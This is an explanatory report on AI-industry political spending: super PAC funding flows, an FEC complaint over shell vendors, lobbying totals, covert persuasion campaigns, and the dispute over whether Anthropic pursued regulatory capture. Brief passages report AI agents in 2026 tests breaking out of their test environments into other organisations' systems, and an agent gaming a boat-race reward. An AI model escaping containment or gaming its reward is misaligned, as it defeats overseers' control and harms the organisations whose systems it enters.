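3. Think Big pays the dollar to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, which it lists as its supplier for television, digital and print advertising, direct mail, text messages, polling and research.
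4. Someone makes the advertisement and buys the airtime. The public filings do not name the firms that did this work.
5. A viewer in Manhattan sees an advertisement against Bores with a notice that Think Big paid for it.

The dates and sums in the first two steps come from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The example is simplified, because the committee already had $39.3 million in the bank on 1 January, much of it from the Brockmans, and nobody can tell whose money paid for which advertisement.

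A viewer who wants to know who is behind the notice has to look up Think Big on the FEC's website, find that nearly all its money comes from Leading the Future, then look up that committee too. The donors are public, but few voters will make two searches over a 30-second advertisement. If Build American AI had paid instead, the search would not reveal the donors. NOTUS explains that a non-profit can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without reporting them as election spending, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". However, federal law does require a report when such an advertisement names a candidate on television or radio shortly before an election.

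### Why the advertisements rarely mention AI

Most of the ads on both sides of the AI contest are about health care, the cost of living or corruption, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One line of attack on Bores was his former job at Palantir, whose software the immigration enforcement agency ICE uses. The subject suited a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but it was an odd choice for a network whose donors include a Palantir co-founder.

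The simplest reason Leading the Future has to avoid mentioning AI in its advertisements is that "this candidate wants safety rules for AI companies" would move many voters towards the candidate. Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told MarketWatch that most people seldom encounter crypto but encounter AI all the time. In the remarks, which newmoney carried, he said they worry about their jobs and about the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Fairshake could leave crypto out of its advertisements because few voters had a view on it, whereas many have a view on AI.

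The donors lose little by leaving AI out of their advertisements, because their message about AI is meant for other politicians. A legislator who is thinking of sponsoring a state safety bill knows who attacked Bores and why, even if the advertisements discussed other issues and voters don't know the reason.

Critics regard this as deception. An activist quoted by Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, called such advertisements "pretextual" and compared them with the crypto industry's campaign against Brown. The objection has some force, since voters who dislike AI may unknowingly help elect the industry's candidate. But the practice is legal and common. Interest groups may raise any subject in their independent expenditures, and most choose the one that works best, as supporters of AI safety rules did.

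### The payments to two Delaware companies

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a non-profit that works for stricter enforcement of election law, filed a complaint with the FEC about the firms that received the money (step 3), not the donors.

By then, Think Big had spent $6.7 million, 96.8 per cent of it on payments to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had spent $4.4 million, about 94 per cent of it on payments to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. The complainants could find no other political client for Lantern, and only American Mission Florida for Summit Ridge. Yet the filings listed each as the supplier of nearly every service a campaign needs, and Summit Ridge even received money for banking fees.

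The law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The committee does not normally have to report whom its suppliers pay. The FEC established this in 1983 for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, on three conditions: the supplier was separate from the campaign, the two had negotiated at arm's length, and the supplier expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions, and that the super PACs should therefore have named the firms that made and placed the advertisements.

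It cites earlier cases in which the FEC took action. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, paid for phone canvassing through his media firm because he did not want to appear linked to the company that did the work, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a supplier to hide payments to an Iowa state senator who had endorsed her.

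A firm that advises a candidate and also buys advertisements for a super PAC supporting her can become a channel for illegal coordination. Outsiders cannot check for this without knowing the firm's name.

The case has two weak points. The evidence that the network controls the companies is circumstantial, and the complaint concedes that the public record does not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. The law is also less settled than the older cases suggest. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against Trump's 2020 campaign committee, reasoning that a committee must name the final recipient only if the company in between is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center calls that view legally flawed and has been fighting the dismissal in court. Its plain-language summary, *Ending the Shell Game*, calls the set-up illegal, which is a stronger claim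 than the complaint's "reason to believe".

The FEC keeps such cases confidential until it closes them, and no finding on this one is publicly known. The network kept sending money through the new companies after the complaint. By late October the total exceeded $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

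### Why the published totals differ

Reported figures for the network's funding range from $50 million to $200 million, depending on whether they count pledges, money received by the main committee, or money received by the whole network. Part of the whole network's money never appears in an FEC filing.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| more than $100 million | August 2025 | pledges to Leading the Future |
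| $200 million | August 2025 | pledges to several pro-AI super PACs, apparently including Meta's |
| $125 million | January 2026 | the network's own total for the second half of 2025 |
| $50.3 million | end of 2025 | money the main committee received, including interest |
| $75.5 million | end of March 2026 | the same, since the launch |
| more than $140 million | April 2026 | the network's own total, affiliates included |

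The $200 million figure comes from a New York Times headline, which referred to "Super PACs" in the plural. Meta announced its California committee at the same time as Leading the Future, and the total is hard to reach without counting Meta's committee.

The $125 million is the most misleading figure, because the network announced it as money raised. NOTUS reported that the network also said it had $70 million left at the start of 2026. If both statements were true, the network would have spent $55 million in about four months. Its three federal committees spent less than $1.5 million outside the network in that time, so its non-profit, Build American AI, and any state groups would have had to spend more than $53 million. Build American AI's main campaign that autumn cost about $10 million.

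The figures fit much better if the $125 million included pledges. The main committee had received $50.3 million, and Conway and Lonsdale had given the affiliates $750,000. Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million in February, and the Brockmans still planned to give $25 million more. That makes about $101 million. The federal committees held about $50 million of the $70 million in cash, and the other $20 million or so was probably in Build American AI's account. That brings the total to about $121 million, and the non-profit's earlier spending could account for the rest. This breakdown is a reconstruction, since the network has not published one.

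The April announcement supports the idea that the network's stated totals included money it had not yet received. Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million arrived in February, yet the stated total rose by only about $15 million, from $125 million to "more than $140 million", so the earlier total most likely already included that gift. If the April total still included the Brockmans' second $25 million before it had arrived, the network had actually received closer to $115 million.

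Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists the same $50 million twice, as $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and as a separate $50 million gift from their firm. The filings show the money once under the firm's name and again under its founders'. Adding up the complaint's list therefore gives $125.1 million, but the gifts total $75.1 million. The wrong total looks confirmed because it nearly matches the network's own $125 million figure, but the match seems to be a coincidence.

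The $75.5 million is the best guide to how much the network could spend on federal elections. Leading the Future sent its two federal affiliates $10 million in December 2025, $10 million in February and $20 million in the second quarter, which left it with $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. By 26 October the network had spent about $34.8 million on federal races, including only $7.4 million on the general election, and it still reported $34 million in cash. With half its money unspent going into the last week, the network was either saving it for the next Congress or had found few races where its support would help. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the largest bet the network or its rivals made on the general election, in South Carolina, failed.

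Totals for "AI super PACs" usually include committees that want stricter AI rules as well as pro-AI ones. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cites one such total, the $43.3 million that the research group OpenSecrets had counted in congressional races by June. The $185 million in the Effective Altruism Forum post also covers both sides.

### Meta's own super PACs

Meta is not among Leading the Future's disclosed donors. It set up its own committees with company funds, and they work mainly in state elections. In August 2025 it announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and it put in $20 million that year. Particle News reported plans to spend tens of millions of dollars in the state on candidates who favour AI. In September Meta added the American Technology Excellence Project, run by a Republican consultant and a Democratic firm, for races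 in other states.

Two more super PACs followed in early 2026. Forge the Future Project backs Republicans and began in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats and began in Illinois. The New York Times reported in February that Meta had set aside $65 million for the four committees, which leaves about $45 million for states outside California.

Meta's total is less than Leading the Future received, but it may go further. A state legislative race often costs well under $1 million, so a few hundred thousand dollars can be the largest sum in the race, whereas it would be a tiny share of the spending in a contested Senate election. Since states were writing the rules that AI companies had to follow, a friendly committee chair in California or Illinois could be worth more to Meta than one more vote in the House of Representatives. Meta also had reasons beyond AI, since the same legislatures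 were considering rules on children's use of social media and the legislators it helps elect vote on those bills too.

### The White House and Innovation Council Action

The Trump administration and Leading the Future both wanted to override state AI laws, but they did not work as one. In October 2025 NBC News reported that the network had irritated White House officials, under a headline that quoted the words "slap in the face". The network planned to help Democrats in midterm elections in which the president's party could lose its majorities in Congress, and one of its leaders had worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

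Both sides had sound reasons. A preemption law needs Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and few Democrats will help an industry that funds only Republicans. The White House had given AI companies much of what they wanted since January 2025 and could reasonably ask why their investors were funding its opponents. A Republican majority mattered more to the president than any one bill on AI.

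By April 2026 there was also a group closer to the president. Axios reported that Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks backed, planned to score members of Congress by their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. A Democrat can pass Leading the Future's test, which is whether a candidate supports a national framework for AI, but is much less likely to score well on support for the president's agenda.

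The public can trace most of Leading the Future's election money to two investors and a married couple. FEC filings do not show who funded Innovation Council Action, which a White House adviser supported, because it is a 501(c)(4).

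## How else did the AI industry spend money on politics?

Companies also spend money on politics between elections. They pay lobbyists to talk to lawmakers and officials, and some investors and executives fund non-profit groups that try to win over the public. The public can see much more of the lobbying spending, because a company that lobbies the federal government must report every quarter roughly how much it spent and on which subjects.

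### Federal lobbying

Eight large technology companies reported spending a total of $71 million in 2025, or nearly $330,000 for each day that Congress was in session, according to a tally by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Five of the eight are major AI developers or supply AI chips.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
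| Meta | $26.29 million | up |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | up 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% |
| Nvidia | almost $5 million | nearly eight times as much |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | up about 70% |

The figures for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Particle News' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and those for Alphabet and Microsoft from Raw Story. Both outlets used Issue One's count.

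Issue One did not include Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz that year. Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter and $910,000 in the second, according to Axios (2025). In the third quarter it spent more than $1 million for the first time, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), which brought its total by the end of September to at least $2.27 million. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.44 million in the first half of the year, some of it on cryptocurrency rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists the firm among those that raised their lobbying budgets in 2025.

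Anthropic and OpenAI kept increasing their lobbying spending in 2026. In the first quarter Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter both overtook Nvidia, but Meta spent $5.99 million, more than the two combined, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies that quarter, about three for every five voting members of Congress.

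Issue One counted no safety groups, but a charity under the fixed-sum test can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Twenty-six charities at that limit would together have spent less than Meta did in 2025, while three could have matched OpenAI. Safety groups set up as 501(c)(4)s have no limit, so safety groups together could approach the lobbying budgets of the AI laboratories, though not those of the largest technology companies.

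These totals are a poor measure of lobbying on AI. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, online safety, taxes, trade and copyright, and their reports don't break down spending by subject. The totals also don't show which side the money supported. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered the AI moratorium in the tax bill, which its chief executive had publicly opposed. It also covered export controls on AI chips, which Anthropic wanted strict and Nvidia wanted loose.

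Companies' federal lobbying totals also leave out a good deal of political spending. Companies report their lobbying of state legislatures separately, under each state's rules, and trade associations such as CCIA file their own reports. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for a new White House ballroom, one of President Trump's favoured projects, and some companies hired people close to his administration, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In addition to their gifts to Leading the Future, Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025.

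### Build American AI

Leading the Future's network includes a non-profit, Build American AI, which incorporated in Nevada in July 2025. Its head, Nathan Leamer, once advised Ajit Pai, a Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In 2025 Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They make the industry's usual case against a patchwork of state rules and argue that one national framework would create jobs and keep the country ahead of China.

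The Leading the Future network softened its position on state laws in 2026. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but after its employees complained, it switched to supporting SB 315, a much stricter Illinois bill on frontier models. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, but only once the legislature had passed it. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul had weakened it. The network gave up little by making either endorsement. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both laws, so the network's largest donors no longer fully agreed.

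Like any 501(c)(4), Build American AI can keep its donors private. It also does not have to publish its income or spending until it files its yearly return with the IRS, so its total budget is unknown. The same rules make it hard to check what similar groups claim. In March 2026, David Sacks welcomed Innovation Council Action, which claimed to have $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no spending by the group in federal or state election records, or on Meta's and Google's advertising platforms. The group said that earlier reports of its spending plans were accurate.

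Leamer caused the main dispute over who funds Build American AI when he told Transformer by text message on 3 May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but that he dealt with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who "run LTF [Leading the Future] which funds my crew". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

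Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, whose money went to the super PAC. That would reconcile his messages with the denials, but it would not explain who paid for the $10 million campaign. Judging by its filings, Leading the Future's main committee could have given the non-profit Build American AI no more than about $1 million in 2025. Most of the campaign's money probably came from people or companies that gave to the non-profit directly, and the public has no way to find out who they were.

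On 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations". It added that groups working on AI policy should not use astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement. OpenAI did not mention Chris Lehane's part in setting up the network. The distinction between OpenAI and Leading the Future seems to have had little effect in Washington. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, quotes the policy strategist Dave Kasten as saying that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants.

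### The Wire by Acutus

Between April and June 2026, journalists and a watchdog group published several reports of covert persuasion by the network's contractors. Much of the reporting came from Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project and has a stake in the dispute. OpenAI subpoenaed his group in 2025, and he says an anonymous X account attacked him personally. He published his first major report in Model Republic, which Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) confirms is The Midas Project's own publication. A reader complained beneath the article that Model Republic did not say who wrote it or funded it.

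*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published on 24 April 2026, is Johnston's investigation of The Wire by Acutus, a news site launched in December 2025. The investigation began with an email to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, another group that OpenAI had subpoenaed. A "Michael Chen" of The Wire wanted Calvin's comments on an AI bill in Tennessee, sent him loaded questions and offered only a written interview.

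He ran its 94 articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed 69 per cent as fully AI-generated and 28 per cent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's publicly readable code was stronger evidence. It contained a form with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. The site also published the log of its automated editing. The typical article went online 10 seconds after someone had dealt with the last problem the software flagged. The software had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

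At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, had taken part. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been glad to share his thoughts with what he believed was a group of independent journalists.

Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site is weaker. He found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Many of the site's articles supported causes of Novus's clients, such as the pharmaceutical industry. Targeted Victory, Moffatt's consulting firm, was also a client. About 15 per cent of the articles were about AI, and they repeated the network's arguments. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that the site also accused PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, of "anti-technology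 extremism" after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Johnston inferred from this that Leading the Future appeared to be funding the site. Landymore, writing in Futurism, called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising". A firm's client list does not show what each client bought, and most of the articles had nothing to do with AI.

Leading the Future replied that it had not known of the platform, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor. Its reply confirms a link between one of the network's contractors and the site, which Johnston had only been able to infer. Nobody has shown that the network's leaders or OpenAI ordered the articles or knew about them.

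The site had almost no readers and has published nothing since the report, according to Plagiarism Today. Johnston noticed that its settings invited AI companies' software to collect the articles, so chatbots might have repeated their claims, though no evidence has emerged that any did.

### Paid influencers

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI was paying social media personalities to promote its message. An agency had offered her a place in the campaign. The rate was about $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to the passages quoted by Obsolete. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her the aim was to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' safety and well-being. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the agencies encouraged influencers to mention jobs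 and data privacy.

An earlier phase had used lifestyle influencers to praise the American AI industry. One of them, who had 1.4 million followers, labelled her video as an advertisement but did not name the payer, a political group seeking to change the law. The omission is probably legal, since the FEC's disclosure rules for advertisements generally do not cover a non-profit's online video that mentions no candidate.

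According to Transformer, Lorenz also reported that the agency said it answered directly to Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. OpenAI told her that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money or other support. Lehane said in another interview that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics". Neither statement contradicts her account of the campaign. It is not known how many influencers accepted the money or whether their videos changed anyone's mind.

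Build American AI has also claimed nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. Johnston objects that it built the list through extensive paid advertising. Many campaign groups recruit that way, and people who sign up after seeing an advertisement may still agree with it, but the number reflects the advertising budget more than public enthusiasm.

### The false "doomer" accounts

The most damaging report, Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, appeared in June 2026 in Lorenz's newsletter, User Mag. It connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn the world about it. "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI incorporated and posted ordinary jokes until October 2025, when the non-profit began its public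 campaign. Both accounts then started posting about AI on the same day.

"Jonathan Doomer" used violent language in posts quoted by Obsolete. One post answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Another boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centres. The rifle post appeared two weeks before the attack on Altman, though the timing does not show that the attacker saw it. People associated with the super PAC blamed the attack on similar inflammatory language.

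Transformer reported that, within days of OpenAI's statement against astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an "outside vendor" was behind several of the accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. Matching dates alone would not prove who ran the accounts. This is the best-documented of the reports on covert persuasion because the group admitted the central fact.

The vendor's purpose is less clear. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and its *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats the posts as an attempt to make safety advocates look dangerous. It also claims that almost nobody shared the accounts' posts except people close to the network, including Vlasto and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Sharing a post does not prove that someone knew who wrote it. The vendor may instead have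 meant "Jonathan Doomer" as a parody, and many of the posts could fit either purpose. Either way, readers who took the account at face value saw a supposed opponent of AI endorsing violence and could not have known that a contractor for a pro-AI group had written the posts.

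## Was Anthropic using fear to win regulation that suits it, as David Sacks said?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would suit it. If he was right, legislators could discount the warnings of the best-known company asking for AI laws. The evidence is stronger for some parts of his accusation than for others. Anthropic did help to shape California's SB 53 and had little to lose from it. But there is little evidence that its warnings are insincere, and the law barely affects start-ups. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted a year later gave the accusation better support, though not in the form Sacks had made it.

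### Sacks and the "doomers"

Sacks had doubted Anthropic's motives for months. In May 2025 he said on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made headlines with the most sensational version of legitimate concerns. "I think that there is an agenda here," he added, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), which takes his side. He accepted that job losses and loss of control over AI were real worries, but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. His example was a forecast that half of white-collar jobs would soon disappear. Amodei had made a narrower claim to Axios that month, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.

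On 9 August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he wrote, five American companies were leapfrogging one another with models of similar ability, and people still had to set the models' goals, prompt them heavily and check their work. He acknowledged that this could change. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that competition between models had made one company's dominance look far-fetched. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with approval.

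His point about competition still looks right after 2026. Amodei has described Anthropic's lead with its Mythos models early that year as several months, and no company has pulled far ahead of the others. His point about human control now looks weaker. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI development work, and in 2026 AI agents under test got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The post also addressed only one version of the danger, because a system that pursues the wrong goal can do harm even if four rivals are equally capable.

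### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a talk that autumn at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published it on 13 October. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) starts with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. Clark argued that with AI, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public otherwise. Leading the Future had launched two months earlier.

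Clark said he was optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid". He was afraid because training can produce goals that nobody intended, because Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, sometimes seemed to act as though it was aware of being a tool, and because AI systems had begun to write parts of the code used to build their successors. He wanted the public to force companies to publish what they knew about job losses, users' mental health and misaligned systems. He also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to use a crisis to win regulation.

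Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to use California to impose laws on the whole country.

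Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The following week, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman's venture firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic, pointing out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use. He said that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

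Amodei replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which listed what the company and the administration had in common, including a $200 million Pentagon agreement and praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He wrote that Anthropic had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment", the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This account was selective, because Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* had welcomed much of the plan but had also asked for stricter controls on chip exports and for transparency standards, two of the subjects on which the company and the White House differed most.

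### What regulatory capture means

The idea of regulatory capture comes mainly from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules mainly serve its interests. Governments can keep new competitors out of a firm's market or suppress substitutes for its product, which the firm cannot do alone. Butter producers, for example, wanted the state to restrict margarine.

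Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. In his example, Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more whisky when the shops were shut. Politicians could cite the Baptists' moral reasons and please both groups.

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In it, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens society, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win. Andreessen was not a neutral observer, since his firm invests in such start-ups.

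A firm can be both a Baptist, who sincerely supports a rule, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. Anthropic could therefore believe its warnings and still be using them to win favorable rules, and profiting from those rules would not prove that it was lying. A law that helps a company is also not necessarily a case of regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), ask for evidence that the industry meant to turn the rules away from the public interest and succeeded. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed. Sacks accused Anthropic of the older kind, in which firms welcome rules because they keep competitors out.

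### Are the warnings insincere?

Clark and Amodei were worried about AI before they co-founded Anthropic. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent kept circling through the same high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on each lap, because this scored more points. Clark recalled the boat in his 2025 essay as an early sign of the problem that still worries him. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so a wish to shape its regulation cannot explain the 2016 post.

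The remaining possibility is that Anthropic sincerely believes AI is dangerous but exaggerates the danger for commercial gain. A firm that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors and customers that the product is powerful. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months before Amodei's statement, so the warnings did not obviously hurt its business.

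Choices that cost Anthropic money are better evidence of its motives than its words. In October 2026 Amodei listed several in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had the first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, offering them only to selected partners for cyber defence. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Amodei is the main source for what these choices cost, but Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, agreed that the cost was substantial. He also thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

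Calvin had his own list. Anthropic had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power and was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. It had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. After Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the company wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration, and later retreated from the letter. Amodei conceded that some of this was badly handled. His general defence was the "race to the top", the theory that a company can raise safety standards across the industry only if it is at the frontier. The theory is coherent, but it would justify almost any increase in speed, so outsiders can infer little about how worried Anthropic is from the fact that it follows the theory.

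Sacks has a fear much like Clark's. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reprinted in December 2026, he said that his "biggest worry" was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He blamed the way Anthropic trains Claude for this. He may be right about the training, but it is an odd worry for someone who thinks fear of losing control is mostly marketing.

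### Did Anthropic drive the state bills?

Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, officially sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature gave it final approval. Nolan calls Anthropic the only major AI laboratory to have backed it.

But Anthropic's part in SB 53 was larger than the date of its endorsement suggests. In July 2025 it proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. That same week Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, expanded his bill along similar lines, citing a report by the governor's expert group. Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic had suggested an early version of the exemption for smaller companies. A year later he told Calvin that the company had "played a key role" in SB 53 and other state laws and had argued for a stronger bill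 than the one that passed. Each account suited its audience, since in 2025 he was trying to calm a White House that disliked state regulation, and in 2026 he was answering safety advocates who thought Anthropic had done too little.

Sacks was right that Anthropic had considerable influence on SB 53, but wrong to hold it "principally responsible" for a national frenzy. Most of the AI bills that state legislatures considered in 2025 had nothing to do with the risks Anthropic talks about. The company was also lukewarm about the two strictest bills on frontier models. In 2024 it asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047, and even then said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In June 2025 Clark said Anthropic had taken no position on New York's RAISE Act and worried that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies.

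Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium does not prove much either. Many state officials in both parties also opposed it. Amodei objected that it would have stopped the states from acting without setting a federal rule instead. He said he preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, which is also the industry's stated position.

### Do the rules burden start-ups more than large firms?

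SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds exempt nearly all small firms, which reverses the usual pattern of small firms paying proportionately more to comply. Training a model above the computing threshold costs at least tens of millions of dollars. A start-up that builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under the law.

Amodei overstated this when he wrote that the law covered only the very largest AI companies. A developer below the revenue line but above the computing threshold still has some reporting duties. It is also unclear whether the law covers firms that build on other people's open models, because it counts the original training run together with later modifications. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) repeats Sacks's examples of American firms that have done this, the coding company Cursor and the laboratory Thinking Machines,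 which both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. That model was probably well below the threshold, but a future one may not be.

SB 53's fixed costs fall most heavily on firms just over its $500 million revenue threshold. If writing the safety plan, reporting to the state and paying lawyers cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.07 per cent for Anthropic at its October 2025 rate of sales. Any protection the law gives Anthropic would therefore be against smaller laboratories, and a cost of 1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to drive one of those out of business.

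Amodei answered that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. This is a fair point about start-ups that pay for Claude. But when a start-up runs a free open model instead, Anthropic loses a sale, and here its interests do diverge from those of small firms.

### What does Anthropic gain?

The best argument for Sacks's claim is that SB 53 requires companies to do what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for handling dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, and it issued long safety reports with its models. A law that makes such documents compulsory adds little work for Anthropic and removes any advantage a competitor could have gained by skipping them. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar plans by mid-2024, and 16 companies promised to write one at a summit in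 Seoul that year, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its closest rivals.

Anthropic's risk under SB 53 is small too. The maximum penalty is $1 million, about what the company took in every 75 minutes in October 2025. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can punish them for breaking their published plans, whereas breaking a voluntary promise harms only their reputation. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. Amodei defends the second document as necessary for flexibility.

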